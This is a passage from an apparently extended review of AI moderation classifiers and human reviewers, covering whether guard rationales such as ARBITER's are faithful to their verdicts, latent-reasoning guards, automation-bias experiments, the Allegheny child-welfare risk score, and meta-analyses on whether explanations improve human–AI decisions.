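ARBITER was trained separately on three datasets. The table gives the average probability of "unsafe" when each version judged prompts from the dataset it was trained on.

| Dataset | Original prompt | First phrase deleted | First three deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
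| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The phrases the guard cites clearly matter to its verdict. On AEGIS 2.0, deleting all of them removes about four fifths of the probability it gives "unsafe". On WildGuardMix, however, the average probability of "unsafe" is still 0.56 after the same deletion, so other parts of those prompts must also support the verdict.

These numbers make the test look like stronger evidence of faithfulness than it is. Deleting "a bomb" from a request to build a bomb makes the request harmless, so any competent guard's score should fall, whether or not the guard had cited those words. Phrases picked by a person or a different model might pass the test too. It would help to compare these results with the effect of deleting other words of similar length, but Islam and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

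The test also covered only prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged. On a dashboard, the rationales for false flags matter at least as much, since those are the flags a reviewer needs to reject. Missed violations have no phrases to test, because the guard's explanation for every "safe" verdict is the fixed text "safe prompt".

The deletion test doesn't cover the written deliberation, but two people checked it by hand on 200 prompts, half of them safe. The deliberation's conclusion matched the guard's final label in about 85% of cases. In the other 15% or so, a reviewer would read an argument that did not support the label next to it. Some of these mismatches may have occurred because the guard has only 40 tokens for the deliberation and ran out before reaching a conclusion.

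The deliberation matched the correct answer in about 80% of the 200 cases. On the full AEGIS 2.0 test set, the guard's labels are right about 86% of the time, judging by its error rates on safe and unsafe prompts. The labels therefore seem to be correct more often than the arguments for them, which would be odd if each label were simply derived from its argument.

### Whether guards need written reasoning

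Developers add reasoning to guards mainly to make them more accurate. A large improvement in accuracy would be indirect evidence that the verdicts depend partly on the reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues trained guards from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same dataset, with and without reasoning. They also trained a "dual-mode" guard whose reasoning a developer can switch on or off. The table gives the guards' F1 scores on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies, such as a ban on financial advice, that were not in their training data.

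| Guard | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning (about 300 tokens) | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence of reasoning (about 15 tokens) | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard benchmarks, reasoning adds less than one point on a 100-point scale, and the dual-mode guard does as well with reasoning off as on. The benefit there seems to come from training on reasoning, since it remains when the guard writes none. On custom policies, the written reasoning helps more, by 3.3 points for the full version. This makes sense because a guard applying an unfamiliar rule can't rely on patterns it learned under the old ones. A reasoning guard is therefore easier to justify on a platform that often changes its policies than on one that rarely does.

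Written reasoning does no better in other comparisons. When Islam and colleagues used ordinary training, making the model argue both sides lowered its F1 score in eight of nine tests compared with no reasoning. ARBITER's good results depend on a training method that gives extra weight to the label and the evidence phrases. Islam and colleagues didn't test that method without reasoning, so it is unclear how much the reasoning contributes.

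*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) presents LeanGuard, a small classifier that judges a text in a single pass and performs about as well as a far larger reasoning guard. The paper suggests that either current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help, or no one has shown that moderation needs it. The results on custom policies give some support to the first possibility.

The dual-mode guard is equally accurate with and without a written rationale, so a reviewer can't assume that a verdict is based on the rationale above it. The rationale may still affect some verdicts, because the two modes could disagree on individual items and have the same average accuracy.

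### Explanations rebuilt after the verdict

Written reasoning is also slow, and several groups have built guards that do the intermediate work in numbers instead of words. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, start with a guard that writes out its reasoning and gradually replace the written steps with internal states, which are lists of numbers that feed into the next step of the computation. The resulting guard, CoLaGuard, goes through six of these steps and then outputs only its labels. Its average F1 score is almost the same as that of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning (83.78 against 83.77), and it takes 0.34 seconds per item instead of 4.4. Llama Guard 3, which uses neither written reasoning nor these internal steps, scores 75.55, though it was trained on different data.

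CoLaGuard produces no rationale for the dashboard to show. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have inherited biases from the reasoning it learned from, and that these biases may be harder to detect than in a model that writes out its reasoning.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), by ARBITER's developers, presents a compromise called LR-Guard, which is trained to carry ARBITER's two hypotheses and deliberation in 32 internal slots. Processing one prompt at a time, it produces a label and evidence phrases in about half a second, compared with almost ten seconds for ARBITER. On request, a separate component turns the contents of the slots into a text explanation, which brings the total to 2.8 seconds. This explanation is generated after the verdict and does not affect it.

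One annotator compared the rebuilt text with ARBITER's own text on 100 prompts. The safe hypothesis kept its meaning in 89% of cases, the unsafe hypothesis in 95% and the deliberation in 84%. All three kept their meaning in 72% of cases. The rebuilt deliberation matched LR-Guard's label in 85%.

This comparison measures how closely LR-Guard's rationale matches the reasoning of a different model, ARBITER, so it does not directly show an auditor why LR-Guard flagged a post. When the two guards reach different verdicts, even a perfect copy of ARBITER's argument would be the wrong explanation for LR-Guard's decision. The component that writes the rationale also has access to the prompt, so it could compose a plausible argument from that and make little use of the slots.

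Islam and colleagues show that the slots affect the verdict. They replaced the slots' contents with those from another prompt. When the other prompt had the same correct label, the guard on average became more confident in that label, and when it had the opposite label, confidence generally fell. To connect the slots to the explanation, researchers would have to make the same swap and check whether the rebuilt text changes accordingly. A text that passed this test would be much better evidence of what the guard had computed.

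*RealGuard* (2026) describes a similar guard with a separately trained "audit decoder". People evaluated 386 explanations, but the paper states that an explanation can be useful for review without reflecting what caused the decision, and that fluent explanations can support incorrect decisions. A rebuilt text is best treated as a hypothesis about the decision, which an auditor can test by changing the input and running the guard again. This requires the platform to have kept the exact input and the same version of the guard.

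### When an unfaithful reason still helps

A defender of these systems could reply that reviewers need to decide whether a comment breaks a rule, and that a rationale pointing to the right phrase and the right rule helps them do so, even if it doesn't show what happened inside the guard. People also give convincing reasons for choices without knowing what shaped them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people did this even when someone had covertly manipulated the outcome of their choice. The paper accepts that a plausible rationale can help communicate a possible reason or assist annotation, but denies that it identifies the source of the decision.

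The reply holds when the reviewer can check the reason. If the dashboard highlights "take care of" and shows the rule on threats, the reviewer can read the thread and decide in seconds whether the phrase is a threat. An unfaithful highlight does no harm here and may save time in a long post.

The reply is less convincing when the rationale refers to something the reviewer can't see. The reviewer can't check "This account has made similar threats before" unless the dashboard also shows the earlier comments. A rationale can also mislead by omission if it directs attention to a harmless phrase in the first paragraph while the real threat is in the fourth. The reply also assumes that reviewers do check, and it takes experiments to find out whether rationales improve or worsen their decisions.

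An unfaithful reason gives even a careful reviewer little help in finding faults in the guard itself. Suppose a guard flags comments in a regional dialect more often than equivalent comments in standard English, and each time gives a sensible-sounding reason about the wording. Reviewers could correct hundreds of these flags one by one without discovering the pattern, because no rationale mentions dialect. To find it, the platform would have to write the same comments in both forms and compare the scores.

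## How people respond to automated flags and scores

To correct a wrong flag, a reviewer has to look for evidence against it and then trust that evidence more than the system. Psychologists have measured how reliably people do this, often using simulated aircraft controls.

### An aid that was right 94% of the time

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked on a simplified flight simulation. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The eight trials, each about eight minutes long, included a total of 100 events on the gauges or the map that required a response.

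Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others, so it was 94% reliable at both tasks. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. The students could catch every failure by checking those instruments.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
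|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Missing an event was an omission error, and following a wrong directive was a commission error. Of the students with the aid, 23% followed all six wrong directives and only one followed none.

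The aid still raised the overall score because it worked on 88 of the 100 events. On the other 12, judging by the totals, students with the aid responded correctly to about 5.6 and students without it to about 11.8. The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. This is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally serious, but a net harm if the mistakes the aid caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented. If the aid had failed on about one event in five instead of one in eight, and students had kept responding in the same way, it would not have raised the overall score.

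On average, the students guessed that the aid was about 81% reliable at announcing events and 82% reliable in its directives. By this measure they trusted the aid too little, but they still overrelied on it. Calibrating their trust would have meant telling them that the aid was more reliable than they thought, which seems unlikely to have made them check it more.

Students made more errors of both types if they felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and the map, and fewer if they thought it gave more wrong directives. (Skitka's commentary reverses the second relationship, but the correlations are negative.) The cause could run in either direction, since catching a wrong directive gives a student reason to think less of the aid.

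### Why people follow a wrong directive

A reviewer could wrongly confirm the flag on "Somebody ought to take care of him" in three ways. They might not scroll up to the message about the hospital. They might scroll past it without taking it in. Or they might read it, understand it, and still decide that the classifier must be right.

Skitka tested the last explanation with a written scenario in which 70 other students imagined flying a twin-engine plane with one engine on fire. The computer recommended turning off engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different accuracy rates for the computer and the gauges. Overall, the students favoured neither source, and when the rates differed they mostly followed the more accurate one. Skitka concluded that people in the simulation had probably failed to check the instruments, since these students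 didn't dismiss contrary evidence when they saw it.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failing to check an aid's diagnosis explains only part of the problem. Their participants, engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed faults. The students could check each diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, and the software recorded every click.

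In one experiment with 88 students, an automated aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the diagnosis, then asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Four had opened every one but could not correctly recall what they showed, and three of them remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it was much lower. Only one student accepted the diagnosis knowing that the readings contradicted it.

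Eleven people are too few to estimate how common each process is, but an earlier experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Of 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the mistake spent much longer on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. A platform's record that a reviewer opened the thread would therefore show that they had the chance to notice the contrary evidence, but not that they took it in.

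### Workload, expertise and practice

Manzey and colleagues relate their results to a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency (insufficient checking of automation) and most forms of automation bias as problems of attention that depend on the person, the situation and the automation together. If they are right, the same reviewer may check flags carefully in a quiet hour and hardly at all in a busy one.

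*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on decision aids, and others in which being answerable for a decision reduced automation bias. Relying on an aid under pressure can also be sensible. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes Wickens and Dixon's argument that operators know the aid is imperfect but depend on it to save their attention for other tasks. Skitka's results do not support this explanation for the flight simulation, since students with the aid followed the moving target no better than those without it and found the work just as difficult.

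Wrong advice from automated aids can mislead experts too. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. The pilots made better decisions with an aid when its advice was right, but worse decisions than with no aid when its advice was wrong. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. On a dashboard, a button that says "remove" might therefore do more harm than a note that says "possible threat" when the flag is wrong. However, Manzey and colleagues found that students were about as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis whether or not the aid also recommended or carried out the repair.

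People have little reason to check an aid that has always worked for them. Some students in Manzey's study saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others saw 20, but there was no reliable difference in how many accepted the wrong diagnosis. Having seen the aid fail mattered more, as 9 of the 44 students who had never seen a failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

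Students' trust ratings fell sharply after that earlier failure, then slowly recovered as the aid worked properly again. Even as their trust recovered, they continued to open about 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among students without the early failure. A manager who watched only the trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that the failure's effect on checking was fading.

In a second simulation, with 144 students, Skitka had some work alone and others in pairs, and added the word "Verify" to the aid's directives for half of them. Neither working in pairs nor the prompt reduced omission errors (missing events the aid didn't announce) or commission errors (following its wrong directives). Telling students that they must verify every directive did not measurably help either. Students whom Skitka taught about both types of error followed fewer wrong directives (2.59 of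 six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training) but missed just as many unannounced events.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

People can also reject or neglect correct warnings. If six flags in seven are false, as in the earlier base-rate example, a reviewer who dismisses every flag without reading it is right about 85% of the time. Even a reviewer who reads them has a reason to finish other work first. The occasional real threat then waits in the queue, or the reviewer dismisses it with the rest.

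De-Arteaga and colleagues describe algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. They cite experiments in which people preferred human judgement even when clear evidence showed the algorithm was more accurate. Repeatedly seeing the same mistake reduces people's reliance further. A moderator who has rejected dozens of flags on the same harmless slang may therefore start to reject the system's correct flags on other subjects.

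Alberdi and colleagues use Joachim Meyer's distinction between two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, means taking no action because it gives none. Someone who has seen many false alarms may comply less but still assume that nothing is wrong when there is no warning. They would then ignore some correct warnings and also miss the problems the system failed to detect.

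False alarms can do harm even if people take every one seriously. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) for specialists who decide whether to call a patient back for tests. Making such software more sensitive usually produces more false marks. Specialists want to work out why each mark is there, which leaves less time and attention for searching the rest of the image. They could then miss a cancer that they would have found without the software, even if they are not complacent.

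A specialist might also start to require stronger signs of cancer in areas that the software has not marked. They might postpone a decision about a slightly suspicious spot until they see the marks, then clear the patient if the spot is unmarked. A moderator reviewing highlighted text could treat an ambiguous sentence outside the highlights the same way.

In this study, the software reduced mistakes by some specialists on some images and increased mistakes by others. Earlier evaluations had found that it helped or made no difference on average, but an average could hide both effects. Some of the specialists said they mistrusted the software, but low trust did not protect them from its influence, just as it had not protected Skitka's students.

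Pilots must treat every automated collision warning as genuine and respond immediately, as Alberdi and colleagues note. This rule avoids part of this problem in aircraft, but a moderation platform would gain little from it, since reviewers are there to reject the false flags.

### Showing how likely a warning is to be right

A graded alarm shows how likely a violation is, instead of only warning that there may be one. Suppose a system raises 100 flags a day and 20 are correct. With only one kind of flag, each has a 20% chance of being correct. Now suppose the system labels 25 of them "likely", of which 15 are correct, and 75 "possible", of which 5 are correct. The reviewer can spend most of their time on the "likely" flags, 60% of which are correct. But the labels don't help the system detect more violations, and if the reviewer skips everything marked "possible", a quarter of the detected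 violations stay online.

A risk score is a graded alarm with many levels. It helps only if people use the number to decide how much weight to give the warning. Skitka's airplane scenario is encouraging, because students who saw reliability figures for both sources generally followed the more reliable one. But their task was much easier than reviewing flags, because the figures were correct by definition, the contrary evidence was already in view, and the students had nothing else to monitor.

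The figures had less influence when one source recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing. In a scenario about a nuclear power plant, 61 students decided whether to shut down a reactor. They tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, the computer or the gauges, even if it was the less reliable one. This tendency was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In another scenario, about possible engine trouble in a car, students preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one.

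Skitka describes this as a bias towards action, but some of these choices are reasonable. Suppose the chance of a fault is initially 50%. A computer that is right 80% of the time then reports a fault, while gauges that are right 90% of the time show none. If the two sources err independently, the chance of a fault is still about 31%, which could easily justify shutting down a reactor. A reviewer may have an equally good reason to act on a weak flag for a bomb threat. Acting on a weak flag for spam would be harder to defend, so a reviewer cannot decide what to do from the reliability figure alone.

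How a dashboard displays a score may affect people's opinions of the tool more than their decisions. *A Balancing Act*, an unpublished draft by Echeverry, tested four displays of the same risk score with 225 people online. Participants read about a possible case of child neglect or abuse and saw a score of 57.5 out of 100, shown on a dial or as an array of icons, with either a percentage or a text label. They then rated the case as low, medium or high risk. The average ratings were almost identical in all four groups (p = 0.5). But people who saw a percentage rated the tool as more useful (4.2 out of 5) than those who saw a label (3.8 or 3.9).

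This is weak evidence. Usefulness was the only one of several questions to show a significant difference, so the result could be due to chance. Echeverry also warns that some participants may have misreported their backgrounds to earn the reward. Everyone saw the same ambiguous case, so the experiment could not measure whether people accepted correct scores and rejected incorrect ones.

Better-calibrated trust would improve decisions only if people used it to decide when to check. The students in Skitka's study knew that the aid sometimes failed, and estimated its failure rate at about three times the true rate, but they could not tell from an overall rate which directive was wrong. A score for each item can point to likely errors, but not if the classifier is overconfident.

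### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing risk scores to workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect. The workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, or send it for investigation. The tool predicts the chance that a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another call, and converts the predictions into a score from 1 to 20. Each point covers a twentieth of the ranked cases, so a score of 20 means that a case is in the highest-risk group, not that harm is certain. If the score for removal risk is 18 or higher, the screen also shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to reject the case.

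De-Arteaga and colleagues could study how workers responded to wrong scores because the tool had a fault. It sometimes entered zeros for information that was in the county's records, which made some scores too high and others too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, using data on 11,802 calls or related reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

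The workers paid attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but the cases they chose changed. Among cases that met the "mandatory" threshold on the recalculated scores, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgement. After screen-in, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in the same range. These outcomes matter because the recalculated score is only what the tool would have shown without the fault, and it could still be wrong about a child.

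Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Outside the highest range of scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates. Some of the 57% may have deserved an investigation because of what the caller said, so the figure is not comparable to the commission error rate in Skitka's experiment. The approval rule also made it easier to accept a mistaken label than to reject it.

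De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had the caller's account and access to the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They also had time to look at this information and experience from before the tool existed. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have revealed the zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. The study was retrospective, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered.

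Other studies of the Allegheny tool have mixed findings. Echeverry cites interviews in which workers had difficulty combining its predictions with their own judgement and relied on it too much. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool's decisions alone would have had larger racial disparities than the workers' decisions. Workers reduced the disparity when they overrode the tool, and this result held when the researchers repeated their analysis with updated county data. The overrides improved one measure of fairness, though a smaller disparity doesn't by itself mean that more of the decisions were right.

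A randomised experiment gives better evidence about whether a score helps. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child protection trial that randomised whether workers could see an algorithm's score for a family. Access to the score reduced both harm to children and racial disparities. Workers did not intervene more often with high-scoring children, which is evidence that they did not follow the tool mechanically. Their discussions also shifted towards topics that complemented the information the tool used. This suggests that a score can help by letting people concentrate on what it leaves out.

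### How a moderation queue differs

The Allegheny hotline handles far fewer cases than a large platform. The county's hotlines record about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), or about 41 a day. Of the TikTok removals mentioned earlier, about 67,000 a day did not come from automated detection. A moderator with a long queue may not have the time that De-Arteaga and colleagues consider important.

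Moderators also have less independent evidence. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and hotline workers had information from a telephone call that the algorithm did not use. A moderator often reads the same words as the classifier and applies a policy that experts disagree about. Moderators are most like the hotline workers when the classifier has assessed only the comment and the dashboard also shows the surrounding thread, the video or the account's history.

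The flight experiment is probably less relevant to omission errors in a queue. Its students could always see the instruments, so they could notice events that the aid missed, but a moderator never sees a post that the system leaves out of the queue. Mammography is a better comparison for long posts and videos, where the reviewer has the whole item but the system marks only parts of it.

In Manzey's life-support simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon learned that the aid had failed, and this experience kept them alert. A moderator who wrongly confirms a removal gets no such signal unless the user appeals and the platform passes the result back. Moderators may therefore not get more of this experience, even though mistakes are more common in a queue of uncertain cases than in Skitka's simulation.

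## Whether rationales improve reliance: evidence across tasks

A rationale can help a reviewer if it makes wrong flags easier to recognise, even if it does not reflect how the guard reached its decision. Researchers have mostly tested this outside moderation, on tasks with known answers such as product reviews, mazes and fact-checking.

### How a rationale could prevent a mistake

Suppose the system wrongly flags "Somebody ought to take care of him" and displays the reason "'Take care of' is a common euphemism for killing." The argument for showing the reason is that the reviewer will read it, check it against the thread, find that it does not fit a man who has just left hospital, and override the flag.

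Each step can fail. A reviewer with a long queue may act on the label and score without reading the rationale. Another may read the rationale instead of opening the thread. A third may check the rationale and accept it because the phrase is a common euphemism, even though it isn't used that way in this comment. Even a reviewer who doubts the flag may confirm it if overriding it takes more effort, as it did for "mandatory" cases at the Allegheny hotline.

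These losses multiply. If reviewers complete each of the four steps 80% of the time, they correct 41% of the wrong flags (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A design that got everyone to read the reason would raise this only to 51%.

A bad rationale can also lead reviewers to reject correct flags. If a guard flags a real threat but highlights a harmless phrase, a careful reviewer may see that the phrase is harmless and reject the flag.

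### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would be a loss of 2.3 points.

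People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), so the result does not mean that AI made people worse. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how both findings can hold. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone was still 4 points more accurate than the combination. When the researchers who ran that experiment used photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%.

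The same pattern appeared across the whole collection. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is mildly encouraging for moderation, because a review queue contains the items on which the classifier is unsure, and reviewers may be more accurate than the classifier on those items. A platform would have to measure whether they are.

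Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence accounted for the differences in results between experiments. This doesn't show that they have no effect, since the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The results varied so widely that an average is a poor guide to any particular dashboard.

A better test compares people who see an AI's answer with people who see the same answer and an explanation. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled 11 such comparisons and found almost no difference. They describe this as no effect compared with "sole AI predictions", by which they mean people who saw only the AI's prediction, not the AI working alone.

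| Comparison | Source | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI vs the better of people or AI alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People with AI vs people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with explained AI vs people alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| People with explained AI vs people with unexplained AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |

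The effect in the third row includes everything the prediction contributed, so it would not support a vendor's claim that explanations work. The fourth row is the relevant one for a platform that already displays flags and is deciding whether to add rationales. Its evidence is thin, with 999 observations in total, and Schemmer and colleagues counted displayed confidence scores as a kind of explanation. They estimate that the effect in a new study could fall anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so some explanations may help a good deal and others may do harm.

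### Explanations with and without feedback

The average may be poor because participants never learned when the explanations were unreliable. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 included outcome feedback, where participants are told the correct answer after each case.

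When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, from 148 results). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, from 24 results), but the interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. For example, a moderator who kept finding out that flags citing "euphemism" were wrong could learn to check those flags first. Without feedback, the moderator would have no way to tell which kinds of sensible-sounding reasons tended to accompany mistakes.

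But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have another cause. Researchers can give feedback only on tasks with a clear correct answer, and such tasks may also make a bad explanation easier to spot. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, such as the type of task, and the direction of the results did not change. Those factors did not include payment for accuracy, which could also make people check more carefully.

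Moderators get little feedback of this kind beyond the occasional appeal, and Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. If their account is right, most moderators work under the conditions in which explanations were associated with a loss.

### Explanations that made wrong advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed their experiments so that blindly following the AI would not be the best strategy. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the test questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned after each item whether they were right.

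All participants with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation and, in some versions, those that supported the opposite answer. For the test questions, it was a short written argument for the recommended answer, sometimes with one for the runner-up.

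The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the screen also highlighted words supporting the recommendation. Highlights picked by a person did not lead to higher accuracy than automatic ones, even though more participants found the human-picked highlights useful.

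The small overall change combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more likely to accept it whether or not it was correct, so they became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation were 5% more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found these mistakes obvious and learned to rely on the AI less. However, the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven test questions, and all participants in a task judged the same items, so different reviews might have given a different result.

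In a sample of written answers from participants who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to validate the AI's reasoning, while 9% said the highlights helped them skim the text. Some may have checked the AI without mentioning it, but these answers suggest that the argument for rationales often fails at its second step, because people don't use them to check the AI.

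The experiment also complicates Berger and colleagues' account, since participants received feedback after every item and explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence score. On beer reviews, people with explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Berger and colleagues' measure would count this as a gain for explanations with feedback, but people who saw the confidence score without explanations did just as well.

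### Explanations that made wrong advice easier to catch

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that accepting advice unchecked is a choice about effort. People compare the benefit of checking with the time and concentration it takes. One can write this as a simple rule, in which a person checks if

p × B > c

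Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is the benefit of catching a mistake, and c is the effort of checking. For simplicity, we assume a check always finds the mistake. An explanation reduces overreliance if it lowers c enough to make checking worthwhile.

To test the idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the explanation condition, the screen also highlighted the AI's path. When the recommended exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

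The highlighted path did not detectably change overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares), which people could easily solve themselves, but it reduced overreliance in large ones (50 by 50). Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes, but did not find one.

They then replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right, down", which gave people the same information but required them to trace the route themselves. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from when people saw only the recommended exit. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

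Participants also responded to the benefit of checking, as the rule predicts. They overrelied less when they earned 50 cents for each correct large maze than when they earned one cent. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check is worth 10 cents under the rule in the first case and 0.2 cents in the second. A moderation team that rewards speed and rarely audits decisions similarly gives its reviewers little reason to check.

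### Whether checking cost explains both results

To explain Bansal and colleagues' results, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging a review was too easy for highlights to save much effort, and that the arguments about the test questions were too complicated to make checking easier. Fok's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Fok also worked on Bansal and colleagues' study.

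This account explains why the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiments didn't help, but not why they made people more likely to accept wrong advice. If an explanation doesn't make advice easier to check, people should do as well as they would without it, as they did with the written directions in the mazes. The explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiments must therefore have had another effect, probably making the advice more convincing.

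In the maze task, every wrong answer came with a path through a wall, so the mistake was easy to see. Explanations of wrong answers to the test questions had no such visible fault. The researchers wrote a logical argument for the wrong option, in the same tone and at the same length as the arguments for correct answers. A participant could read it carefully and come away more convinced. Making answers easier to check therefore reduces overreliance only if the check is likely to expose a mistake.

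The account may also be too flexible. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute one disappointing result to an easy task and another to a difficult explanation, and almost any failure could be explained afterwards in one of these ways. A stricter test would first measure how long people take to solve a task alone and to check the explanation, then use those times to predict where explanations will help. The maze experiments come close to this, because the researchers set the difficulty themselves and preregistered most of their predictions.

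Bansal and colleagues gave feedback throughout, while Vasconcelos and colleagues gave it only during training, so differences in feedback do not explain the conflicting results. The confidence score may matter more. All of Bansal and colleagues' participants with AI help saw one, so their experiments measured what an explanation adds to a score. The maze experiments had no score, so the explanation may have been able to help more. A dashboard that already displays risk scores is closer to Bansal and colleagues' setup.

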